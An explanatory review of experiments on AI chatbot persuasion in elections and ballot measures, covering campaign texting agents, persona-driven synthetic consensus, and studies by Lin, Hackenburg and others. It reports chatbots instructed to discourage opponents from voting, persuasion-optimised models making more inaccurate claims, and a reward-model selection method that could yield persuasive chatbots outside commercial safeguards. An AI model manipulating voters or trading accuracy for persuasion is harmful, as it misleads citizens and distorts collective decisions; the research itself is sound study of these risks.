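# Language models as tools of persuasion and misinformation in votes and group decisions

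## Collective decisions, persuasion and misinformation: the terms and the starting point

Language models are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and write replies to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. Campaigns, governments and private individuals can use them to argue a case with many people at once, to answer voters' questions, or to pose as members of the public. Each use can affect a collective decision, which is a choice a group makes by combining many people's judgments through voting, discussion or both. Examples include elections, referendums and the decisions of juries, committees and citizens' assemblies. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, note that some accounts of democracy stress voting and others negotiation or deliberation, and that language is indispensable to all of them.

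In the last week before a state election, a voter might get a text message from a group that supports one of the candidates. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) describes a similar message, which offered a "virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions". The voter might reply and discuss the candidate's record with the assistant, then later ask ChatGPT to explain the rest of the ballot. Before going to bed, the voter might read a local forum where a dozen accounts are complaining about the opposing candidate, several of them run by machines and controlled by one operator.

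The text exchange is private, so opponents can't see it or answer it. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports that a human almost always writes the first message and the software takes over once the recipient responds. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes that software as a language model loaded with campaign-approved material and instructions on how to engage voters. The voter may also know little about who is sending the messages. A woman in Cleveland who receives up to five political texts a day told Javaid, "I really have no idea who's on the other side of that."

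ChatGPT influences people through the information it supplies. Nobody has instructed it to take a side, but its answers still include some facts, leave out others and get some wrong. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate that people ask chatbots 650,000 questions about politics every week. An AI-marketing platform produced the estimate for a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, so it deserves some caution.

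The machine-run accounts on the forum can influence the voter without making a single good argument, because their effect depends on what the voter comes to believe the neighbours think. This method was in use before language models could write the posts. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) describes how Russia's Internet Research Agency ran accounts that pretended to belong to Black Americans and to conservative activists. A language model lowers the labour cost of such personas, and enough of them can produce synthetic consensus, a false appearance of wide agreement.

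### Models, prompts and post-training

The campaign's texting agent and the general assistant may run on the same underlying model. The difference between a persuasive chatbot and an ordinary one is usually the *prompt*, the text the model receives as instructions and responds to. The prompt includes the user's question and any standing instructions from the company or campaign that operates the chatbot, which the user normally doesn't see. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) wrote eight prompts for their persuasive chatbots. The plainest contained only the instruction to be as persuasive as possible. In another, the instruction was to give large quantities of facts and evidence, and in a third, to draw out the person's own views before making any argument.

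*Post-training* is the further training that a developer gives a model, after it has learned from a huge body of text, to shape how it behaves. Ordinary post-training turns a text predictor into a polite assistant, but the same techniques can make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues took roughly 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment and trained models to imitate them. They also trained a scoring model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would move a person's opinion most. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least twelve candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

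Anyone with an account can write a prompt, but post-training takes data and some skill. It no longer takes a large company's resources, because many freely available models are small enough to run on a laptop.

### Persuasion, deception and misinformation

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues) defines persuasion as any deliberate effort to change what someone thinks or does towards a particular end. When a chatbot is instructed to persuade, the intention belongs to the people who wrote the instructions. An ordinary chatbot fits the definition less well, because it may change a voter's opinion without anyone intending it to. In that case, "influence" is the safer word.

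Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define persuasion as an appeal to a person's thinking that the person could in principle resist, which excludes coercion. They distinguish rational persuasion, which openly offers reasons and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. They treat deception as the kind of manipulation that works by creating false beliefs.

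True statements can be used to deceive. For example, a chatbot could list the ten school-funding bills a candidate voted against and omit the forty the candidate voted for. Every item on the list would be correct, but a voter could conclude that the candidate opposes school funding. Jones and Bergen give the selective use of facts as their example of a case with no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation. This kind of deception is also hard to measure. Hackenburg and colleagues rated the accuracy of their chatbots' claims one at a time, and a test like that would rate the list of ten votes as fully accurate.

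A true message can also come from a fake source. Goldstein and colleagues define influence operations as covert or deceptive efforts to influence an audience's opinions, whether or not the content is true. Posting an accurate statistic on a forum under the identity of an invented nurse would count.

A statement can also be false without anyone intending to deceive. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* gives an example from the political consultant Matt Lusty, who asked ChatGPT in 2024 which candidate a "MAGA Republican" should vote for. ChatGPT recommended one, falsely stating that Donald Trump had endorsed that candidate. Nothing in the article suggests that anyone planned the error. Language models produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations, without being instructed to. A voter who believed the claim and repeated it to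 a friend would not have meant to deceive them.

The usual terms for false information depend on the state of mind of the person who spreads it. In *Information disorder*, Wardle and Derakhshan (2017) used "misinformation" for false content spread without intent to harm and "disinformation" for false content spread to cause harm. They added "malinformation" for genuine information spread to cause harm. Wardle (2019) put more weight on what the person knows, saying that someone who shares misinformation does not realise it is false or misleading.

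These definitions suit human gossip better than machine output, because researchers dispute whether a language model has beliefs or intentions. A broader usage avoids this dispute by defining *misinformation* as any false or misleading information, whatever the intention behind it, and *disinformation* as misinformation that somebody spreads to deceive. The false endorsement was misinformation from the start, and it would have become disinformation if a rival campaign had noticed the error and deliberately passed it on.

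### How to read a persuasion experiment

If a campaign texts ten thousand people and then finds that most of them support its candidate, it has learned very little about whether the texts persuaded them. People who answer political texts may have favored the candidate already. Researchers avoid this problem by randomly choosing who receives the persuasive message.

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited British adults online, gave each of them one political issue, and asked them to rate their agreement with three statements about it on a scale from 0 to 100. They randomly assigned some participants to talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular position, and others to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations could run from two to ten turns and lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Afterwards, everyone rated the same statements again. The persuasive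 effect is the average final rating in the persuasion group minus the average final rating in the control group. The initial ratings help make this estimate more precise.

The choice of control affects what an experiment can show. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports an experiment in which three quarters of the participants discussed policy proposals with a chatbot and the rest chatted with it about travel. Half of the twelve policy topics concerned chatbots, so simply using one might have changed people's answers. Because both groups used a chatbot, any difference between them must come from what they discussed.

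In an invented example, two thousand voters rate a proposal to lower the voting age and are randomly split into two equal groups. Both groups start at an average of 50. The first group averages 58 after talking with a persuasive chatbot, and the second averages 51 after talking about travel. The chatbot's effect is 7 points, which is the first group's rise of 8 minus the second group's rise of 1.

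An effect of 7 points on such a scale is an average. Everyone might have moved by 7 points, or one person in ten by 70, so it does not mean that 7 percent of people changed their vote. Effects on a yes-or-no question are easier to interpret. If 44 percent of the persuaded group would vote for the proposal and 41 percent of the control group would, the effect is 3 percentage points, or three additional supporters for every hundred people who had the conversation. Relative figures can make small differences sound large. A chatbot with an effect of 8.4 points is "20 percent more persuasive" than one with an effect of 7, although the difference is 1.4 points.

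Some experiments compare a chatbot with another form of persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which some participants watched a human advocate on video for 30 to 60 seconds and others talked with a chatbot for up to 500 seconds. This design can show whether the chatbot persuades more people than a familiar campaign tool, but it cannot cleanly separate the effect of conversation from the effect of several extra minutes of argument.

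Participants who drop out can also bias the results. If a chatbot irritates people who disagree with it into quitting, those who stay will look persuaded even if nobody changed their mind. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants after random assignment, with some sign that dropout differed across conditions. They recalculated their results assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, and the main findings held.

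### Campaign persuasion before language models

The natural comparison for a chatbot's effect is the effect of existing campaign methods, which has been measured most systematically for television-style advertising. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, they drew a new representative sample and randomly assigned its members to see either campaign advertisements or a placebo advertisement for car insurance. Participants then rated the candidate whom the advertisement had promoted or attacked and said how they intended to vote.

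On average, an advertisement moved the candidate's rating 0.05 points in the intended direction on a scale from 1 to 5, a little over one percent of the scale's range. The average effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage points, with a margin of error running from about 0.7 points in the opposite direction to about 2.1 in the intended one, so the experiments could not rule out zero effect. A later list of *Errata* corrects eight small mistakes in the paper, none of which changes a conclusion.

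An advertisement can have a small average effect even if it affects some voters strongly. It might appeal to one party and repel the other, or work only in states where the race is close. Coppock and colleagues designed the study largely to look for such patterns and found little sign of them. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to a similar degree, attack advertisements worked about as well as promotional ones, and living in a battleground state made no clear difference.

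They also point out that a reader could easily have got the opposite impression from four of the weekly experiments alone, which gave large and statistically significant results, three of them in the wrong direction. If journals had published only those four, theorists would have tried to explain what was special about those weeks. Any single striking experiment with a chatbot could mislead readers in the same way.

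Survey experiments can ensure that people see an advertisement, but real campaigns cannot. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) therefore ran a randomised field experiment with advertisements that were shown more than 1.1 million times, and compared the Democratic vote share across precincts. They again found a small effect, and they cite earlier research in which the effects of campaign messages faded quickly.

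In *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), a news release from Yale University, Coppock says that effects this small could still decide a close election. If 100,000 voters in a two-candidate race all see an advertisement that moves 0.7 percent of them from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 1,400 votes. That figure depends heavily on the assumptions that every voter sees the advertisement and that the other side has none of its own.

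All of this evidence concerns fixed messages, which cannot respond to the reader. In January 2023 Goldstein and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Stanford and Georgetown, warned that language models would make propaganda cheaper and so attract more propagandists. They also warned that varied machine-written text would be harder to discover than the copied-and-pasted messages that had exposed earlier operations, and they foresaw a new tactic, one-on-one conversations with a chatbot. They called their assessment inherently speculative, and there was little experimental evidence at the time to check it against.

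## How far a conversation with a chatbot moves voters

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, December 2025) supplied much of the missing evidence, with experiments on three national elections and one state ballot measure. In all four, people rated their preferences before and after exchanging a few messages with a persuasive chatbot.

For the 2024 American presidential race, the researchers recruited 2,306 people through two online survey platforms. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump) and said how likely they were to vote. About half then picked the policy issue that mattered most to them from a list of 19, and the rest picked a personal quality such as integrity or experience. Everyone wrote a few sentences about why their choice mattered and how the candidates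 differed on it. The researchers gave the chatbot all of this and randomly assigned it to argue for Harris or for Trump. The conversation lasted three rounds.

The chatbot was prompted to take a "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based" approach to two goals. The first was to move the person towards its assigned candidate. The second was to encourage that candidate's supporters to vote and give the other candidate's supporters reasons to stay at home, for example that a single vote won't change the result.

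In 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians (on Mark Carney against Pierre Poilievre) and 2,118 Poles (on Rafał Trzaskowski against Karol Nawrocki). This time everyone discussed a policy issue, and no chatbot was told to discourage voting. Some chatbots were given altered instructions, such as to avoid facts, and the table leaves them out.

| Election | People compared | Gap in candidate preference (0 to 100 scale) | Gap in stated vote (percentage points) |
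|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | 3.1 for Harris, 2.2 for Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 766 | 10.0 | 8.4 for Carney, 9.8 for Poilievre |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | 523 | 9.9 | 9.5 for Trzaskowski, 6.3 for Nawrocki |

Each gap is the difference between people who talked with a chatbot favoring one candidate and people who talked with a chatbot favoring the other. None of the three experiments had a group that discussed a neutral topic. The gap therefore combines the effects of two chatbots persuading in opposite directions, and each accounts for half of it on average. In Canada, people moved 4.6 points towards Carney after talking with the chatbot that favored him, and 5.2 points towards Poilievre after talking with the other one.

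### Opponents, supporters and stated votes

The most widely quoted figures cover only voters who initially favoured the other candidate. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris in roughly six minutes. The usual figure for Canada and Poland is about 10. In the published exchange with the journal's reviewers, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the researchers use that figure for the percentage-point change in stated vote among people who had first backed the other candidate. Comparing 4 with 10 can therefore mean comparing a change in a rating with a change in votes. The table compares the three countries on the same basis, and the American effect there is less than a third of the effect in either Canada or Poland.

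Lin and colleagues found that opponents changed their ratings more than supporters did. Some of that difference comes from the scale, since a person who starts at 98 can hardly move further up. People who give an extreme answer also tend to give a slightly milder one when asked again, whatever happened in between. Without a neutral group, the researchers could not subtract this drift. The overall gaps between the two groups avoid this problem because both groups drift alike.

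One reviewer objected that a voter can move from 100 to 98 without any consequence, and the researchers responded with a separate question about how participants would vote if the election were held that day. After the conversation, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points among people who had talked with the pro-Trump one. The average advertisement that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested moved vote choice by 0.7 points, although their participants and comparison groups were different. The effects on the same question were much larger among Canadians and Poles. They grew again when Poles considered a runoff between the two main candidates, to 11.4 points for Trzaskowski and 13.3 for Nawrocki.

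The American chatbots also made supporters of their own candidate somewhat keener to vote, by 2.4 points on a 100-point scale for Harris supporters and 2.6 for Trump supporters. Their attempts to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting had no detectable effect.

### The Massachusetts ballot measure

In the week before the November 2024 election, Lin and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on Question 4, a Massachusetts proposal to legalise and regulate certain psychedelic drugs. They grouped 501 participants by their initial support for legalisation. Strong opponents (below 20 on the scale) talked with either a chatbot arguing for a yes vote or one arguing that cats are better than dogs. Strong supporters (above 80) talked with either a chatbot arguing for a no vote or the one arguing for cats. Everyone in between was randomly assigned a chatbot arguing for a yes or a no vote.

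Strong opponents who heard the case for legalisation ended 14.8 points more favorable to the measure than those who heard about cats. Strong supporters ended 5.6 points less favorable than their comparison group. Among people with views in the middle, those who heard the case for the measure and those who heard the case against it ended 22.7 points apart.

These comparisons account for the drift away from extreme answers, because the people who discussed pets would have drifted too. But the groups are small. Only 99 people were strong opponents, and the margin of error around their 14.8 points runs from about 6 to about 24. The middle group's 22.7 points is also hard to compare with the election figures, because it again compares two opposing chatbots and covers only people without a strong view, while the election experiments included committed partisans.

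### Why the presidential race was harder to move

In their reply to the reviewers, the researchers suggested that a few more facts made little difference because Americans had already heard so much about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. The larger effect on a state psychedelics measure fits this explanation, since such a measure gets far less coverage than a presidential race. So does the smaller effect on people more involved in politics, but they tend to have firmer loyalties as well as more knowledge, and either could have made them harder to persuade. The experiments did not vary how much participants knew beforehand, and the researchers offered prior knowledge only as one potential explanation for others to investigate.

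Another reviewer pointed to polarisation. American opinions were more fixed than Canadian or Polish ones. A statistical model based mainly on people's starting ratings accounted for 94 percent of the variation in their final ratings in the United States, compared with 79 percent in both Canada and Poland. Party loyalty could explain the difference, but so could years of exposure to the same two politicians.

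Part of the difference comes from the design of the experiments. All the Canadians and Poles discussed policy, but half of the Americans discussed a candidate's personal qualities, and among them the two groups ended only about 1.9 points apart. Among the Americans who discussed policy, the gap was about 3.8 points, still well under half the Canadian figure. The choice of model probably matters less, because the three models that Lin and colleagues used in Canada were about equally persuasive and the two in Poland did not differ significantly.

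The turnout instructions may also have affected the results. Two of the reviewers, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, noted that a chatbot could praise Trump to a Harris supporter while also urging that person not to vote. All the chatbots that American participants talked with were told to influence both candidate preference and turnout, so the effect of combining the two tasks is unknown.

There is better evidence that chatbots' effects on voters differ between elections and ballot measures than there is for why they differ. Question 4 was not as familiar to voters as the presidential race, had no candidates, and was measured on a different response scale. We can't tell from one experiment on one measure how much each of these differences contributed.

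### Paid participants and polite answers

People who sign up for surveys and agree to talk with a chatbot may be easier to persuade than people who would ignore it. Random assignment does not correct for this, because everyone in both groups has already agreed. Dropping the 65 Americans who failed an attention check left the gap almost unchanged, at 3.0 points, but that shows only that careless answers did not distort the result. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* acknowledges that getting voters to talk with a campaign's chatbot, especially voters on the other side, would be a major challenge. The participants were not unusually talkative, with opening messages averaging about 32 words in the United States and 15 in Poland.

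Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Accounts differ on how much they knew about the study's purpose. Nature Asia (2025) says they knew the AI would try to persuade them. The paper's supplement says the American instructions called the AI neutral and non-judgmental, and said the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. Even so, many people could presumably have guessed that the AI was trying to persuade them after three rounds of praise for one candidate.

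Lin and colleagues did not test directly whether participants changed their answers out of politeness, but politeness does not easily explain several of their results. When Canadian chatbots were told to avoid facts, the gap between the groups fell from 10.0 points to 4.2, even though each chatbot's aim was just as obvious. Americans ignored the advice to stay at home. In the Massachusetts experiment, people who changed their ratings of psychedelics kept roughly the same ratings of cannabis. Politeness could still explain some of the effect, but the design does not show how much.

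All of these outcomes are based on what participants said. The researchers debriefed participants before election day to avoid influencing a real result, so they could not measure whether anyone voted differently.

### A month later

Only the American experiment included a follow-up, in which 84 percent of participants answered the questions again more than a month after the conversation. Lin and colleagues estimate that about a third of the original effect remained, or a quarter assuming everyone who did not return had gone back to their first opinion.

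The researchers based their estimate on how well each person's movement immediately after the conversation predicted their distance from the starting point at the follow-up. For every point of immediate movement, they found 0.34 points of later movement. But people's ratings vary slightly each time they are asked. The rating taken right after the conversation therefore adds information about where a person really stands, and it would help predict the follow-up rating even if the chatbot's influence had disappeared. The researchers tested their method on simulated data, but the simulations did not include this variation in the first two ratings.

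A more direct test is to compare the two randomised groups again. By the follow-up, the gap in candidate preference had shrunk to 26 percent of its original size, less than one point, and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The experiment was too small to detect a gap that size reliably, so this does not show that the effect had vanished. On stated vote, people who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3.0 percentage points more likely to choose Harris, a result right at the researchers' threshold for significance, but the two groups did not differ in their support for Trump.

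### How accurate each side's claims were

Lin and colleagues gave every candidate's chatbot the same instruction to stick to facts, then used a Perplexity model that could search the web to rate the accuracy of the messages from 0 to 100. The pro-Trump messages scored 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris ones. The gap was largest in the opening message and narrowed as the conversation went on. The researchers then had 12 other models write opening messages from the details of 400 participants, and found the same imbalance.

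The chatbots for Poilievre and Nawrocki, the more conservative candidates, also scored lower for accuracy than those for their opponents, by about 5 and 6 points. On psychedelics, the two sides scored about the same. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same journal, Vargiu and Nai (2025) find the weaker accuracy of right-wing arguments particularly concerning.

Two checks give the ratings some support. On a set of 207 news articles, a Perplexity model agreed with professional fact-checkers more closely than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. A panel of about 800 Democrats and Republicans also agreed, on average, with the rating of each of the 80 chatbot statements it reviewed. But the panel saw each rating before judging it, and some statements lost points for opinion as well as error. A pro-Harris passage about her transparency scored 0 because the rater found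 it subjective and biased. A passage crediting Trump's tax reforms with economic growth scored 25, partly because it ignored trends that had begun under Obama. The 22.5 points therefore reflect one-sided claims as well as false ones.

### Seven models and a campaign video

Lin and colleagues had to use results from other experiments to compare their chatbots with advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reports a more direct comparison from two experiments, conducted in August and November 2025 with 19,145 participants in total. The topics were raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour and letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. In August, the chatbots argued for the tuition policy and against the higher wage.

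On tuition, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the human advocate's video raised it by 13.5, compared with a placebo group that watched an unrelated video. On the minimum wage, the chatbots had an effect of 13.6 points, but a technical fault replaced the advocate's video with a blank page. The researchers instead used a result from an earlier experiment, in which a similar video had an effect of 9.7 points. Reweighting that result to match the new participants reduced it to 5.9. The chatbots were 2.3 times as persuasive as the video with this adjustment and 1.4 times without it, so the tuition result is more reliable.

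These effects are much larger than the American results on Harris and Trump, but the researchers measured something easier to change. They counted anyone who agreed with the chatbot's side at all, so a person who moved from "neither" to mild agreement counted in full. Even the short video's effect was almost twenty times that of the average presidential advertisement in the study by Coppock and colleagues. The ratio of the chatbot's effect to the video's is more informative than either figure alone, though it partly reflects the extra minutes people spent with the chatbot.

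The comparison with a video also reduces the worry that participants said they agreed out of politeness, since both groups could see which side they were supposed to take. Some of the worry remains, because a long exchange may create more pressure to agree than a video does. The participants again came from a paid online panel, and they gave their opinions immediately afterwards, so the study did not measure how long the effects last.

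In November, each chatbot argued against whatever position the participant had just taken. All four models moved people further towards the liberal side (26.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5) than towards the conservative one (11.8 points). Since participants' own opinions determined which case they heard, the difference could mean that the models argue the liberal case better or that the conservatives on this panel were easier to move.

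Both experiments also compared a plain prompt with the fact-heavy "information prompt", the most effective of the eight prompts Hackenburg and colleagues had tested. The table gives each model's effect in percentage points, with both topics combined.

| Model | Experiment | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | August | 16.4 | 18.2 |
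| GPT-4.1 | August | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 | August | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | November | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | November | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | November | 10.4 | 13.7 |

In the averages over both prompts, the Claude models came first each time and Grok 4 came last or close to it. Such rankings depend on the prompt, though. GPT-5 has the highest figure in the table with the plain prompt and one of the lowest with the information prompt.

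The researchers conclude that the information prompt helped Claude and Grok and hurt GPT. The evidence that it hurt GPT is much stronger. In August the gains for Claude and Grok were under one point, well within the range of chance, and their November gains were larger but more uncertain. GPT lost 4.4 points in August and 9.4 in November, with a different version of the model each time.

This is consistent with the Canadian and Polish experiments, where chatbots became less persuasive when Lin and colleagues made them avoid facts. The information prompt instructed models to use more facts, when they may already have been using plenty.

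## What makes these conversations persuasive

Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters, but each chatbot combined a model, a prompt and some knowledge of the person, so its effect could have come from any of them. Hackenburg and colleagues varied these ingredients separately in three experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) gives the number of participants as nearly 77,000, but this includes people more than once if they took part in more than one experiment. The number of individuals was 42,357.

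The table gives the average gain from each change, in points on the study's 0 to 100 scale. For comparison, the average conversation had an effect of about 9 points.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Scoring model picks each reply, freely available models | 2.3 |
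| Scoring model picks each reply, companies' own models | 0.6 |
| Prompt asks for facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Model receives personal information | 0.4 |
| Conversation instead of a written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

### Model size

The researchers measured a model's size by the computation used to train it. To compare sizes fairly, they gave a range of freely available models the same ordinary training in conversation. The smallest model shifted people's views by 1.2 points, which could have been chance, and the largest by 8.7. Among these models, each tenfold increase in computation added about 1.8 points.

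The pattern was much weaker among models that companies had post-trained themselves. For these models, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with a gain of 0.3 points, with a margin of error from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 1.9. By outside estimates, Grok-3 took about twelve times as much computation to train as GPT-4o, yet its effect was 9 points, compared with nearly 12 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

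The August 2024 version of GPT-4o gives a closer comparison because it is thought to be the same size as the newer version. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, while the researchers estimate that even a hundredfold increase in computation would add only 3.2 points. They attribute the newer version's advantage to post-training, but OpenAI's methods are not public, so the experiment can't show which part of the training was responsible or whether OpenAI was aiming for persuasiveness.

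### Training a model to persuade

For their own persuasion training, the researchers used the two methods described earlier. One trained a model to imitate highly persuasive conversations, and the other added a scoring model that chose each reply.

Imitation added 0.3 points, which could be due to chance. One possible reason is that some people changed their opinions a lot because they were easy to persuade, and copying what the chatbot said to them won't help persuade anyone else. The scoring model worked much better, adding 2.3 points to the freely available models' initial effect of 7.3.

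The widely quoted gain of 51 percent comes from the smaller of those models, Llama 3.1 8B. The scoring model raised its effect from 5.9 points to 9.0, slightly above that of the older GPT-4o. The larger Llama model's effect rose from 7.6 to 9.8, a gain of 28 percent. The companies' own models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. A campaign already using a leading model should therefore expect a gain far below 51 percent.

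Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could use this method to build a highly persuasive chatbot and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. The small Llama model does run on a laptop, but the scoring model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained through OpenAI's service. Anyone repeating the method would need a substitute for the scoring model and a large set of conversations with measured changes of opinion to train it on.

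### Prompts and the number of claims

The eight prompts were instructions to the chatbot on how to argue. Several came from well-known theories of persuasion, such as *deep canvassing* (drawing out the person's views first) and *moral reframing* (presenting a policy in terms of values the person already holds).

The researchers also had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims each chatbot made. "Nurses' pay has fallen behind inflation since 2010" would count, but "nurses deserve better" would not. GPT-4o's counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. The number of such claims in a conversation is its *claim density*. The next table covers one large round of conversations, all with GPT-4o.

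| Strategy in the prompt | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with the plain prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | 8.0 | +2.7 |
| Debating techniques | 3.9 | +1.1 |
| Free choice among all the strategies | 3.4 | +0.9 |
| Showing that other people agree | 3.3 | +0.2 |
| Storytelling | 2.2 | +0.8 |
| Plain prompt | 1.6 | – |
| Moral reframing | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Deep canvassing | 0.9 | −0.7 |

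Across all three experiments, the facts-and-evidence prompt had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain prompt, which is the 27 percent gain the study reports for prompting. Moral reframing and deep canvassing again did worse than using no strategy. The researchers point out that this applies only to chatbots, since sympathetic listening may be more persuasive from a person than from a machine.

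Prompts that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. Claim density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect across the experiments' conditions, and for 75 percent among the companies' own models. Because the researchers assigned the prompts at random, the people who heard many claims were not a more persuadable group to begin with. But a prompt that asks for facts, besides adding claims, may also make a chatbot sound more confident or keep it on the subject.

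The scoring model's results fit this account less well. With it, the freely available models made only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, those claims would account for about a third of a point, but the scoring model added 2.3 points. Most of its gain must have come from something other than the number of claims, such as which claims the chatbot chose or how it presented them.

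*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reports contrary evidence from newer models. The same facts-and-evidence prompt did not increase persuasion overall, and it made GPT models less persuasive. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on how prominently the chatbot used each of ten strategies. Heavier use of sources and numbers had almost no relation to how far people's views shifted. Views shifted more when the chatbot urged people to do something, such as sign a petition or call a representative, and less when it openly disputed what they had said.

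These patterns do not establish causes either. A chatbot may suggest calling a representative only once the person has started to agree, and may argue back only when the person resists. Rating how prominent the evidence was is also cruder than counting claims. The chatbots typically wrote about 750 words per conversation, so their replies may all have contained enough facts that a few more made no difference.

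### Personal information

Concern about *microtargeting*, the tailoring of political messages to individuals, grew after claims that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done this in 2016. A language model could make the practice much cheaper by writing a different argument for every voter.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising a conversation. They put the person's initial rating and stated reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations paired with such information, and gave the information to the scoring model. The last two methods also used details such as age, gender, education and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, with an uncertainty range of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than a point in any experiment.

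*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), by contrast, describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive, and cites a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which it raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2 percent. The share of people persuaded rises by less than the odds do. If half of an audience would have been persuaded anyway, 81 percent higher odds would bring the share to about 64 percent. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the finding as GPT-4 outperforming human debaters when it had demographic details about its opponent, so some of the advantage could have come from replacing a human with a model rather than from the personal data. The same paper notes that other large studies found little benefit from microtargeting over a strong general prompt.

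Personalisation can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared charity appeals written for the reader's own demographic group, for a different group, or for no particular group. Appeals aimed at the right group raised more money than general ones in only one of its two studies. Appeals aimed at the wrong group did worst in both. A campaign with an out-of-date voter file would risk sending voters appeals meant for a different group.

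Few experiments have tested personalisation directly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that had explicitly built it in. The estimate of 0.43 points is the most precise of those discussed here, but it measures only the effect of giving the chatbot information about the voter in advance. A chatbot without that information can still respond to what the voter writes. Personalisation can help only to the extent that different people respond to different arguments, and Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found little sign of that with campaign advertisements.

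### Conversation compared with a written message

In two of the experiments, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by the model instead of having a conversation with it. The conversations were more persuasive than the messages by 2.9 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 points with GPT-4.5.

A month later, the researchers asked the GPT-4o participants for their opinions again. Compared with the control group, the effect of the conversation had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, and the effect of the short written message from 6.1 to 3.0. The conversation now had almost no advantage over the message. Given the margins of error, the true difference could be a point or more, but the conversation's lead had clearly shrunk. In a second set of conversations, on a wider range of issues, 42 percent of the effect remained after a month.

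For a campaign, a conversation works better than a written message if the person is about to vote. If the election is weeks away, the message may persuade them nearly as much, and it is much easier to get someone to read 200 words than to chat for nine minutes.

### The loss of accuracy

The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate all 466,769 claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100. Its ratings agreed closely with those of the professional fact-checkers on the same 198 messages. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81 percent did.

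Several of the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was prompted to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the figure fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower.

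The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the facts-and-evidence prompt and fewer than 10 with the other prompts. At those rates of accuracy, a voter would hear roughly 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones in a conversation with 25 claims, compared with about 8 and 2 in a conversation with 10.

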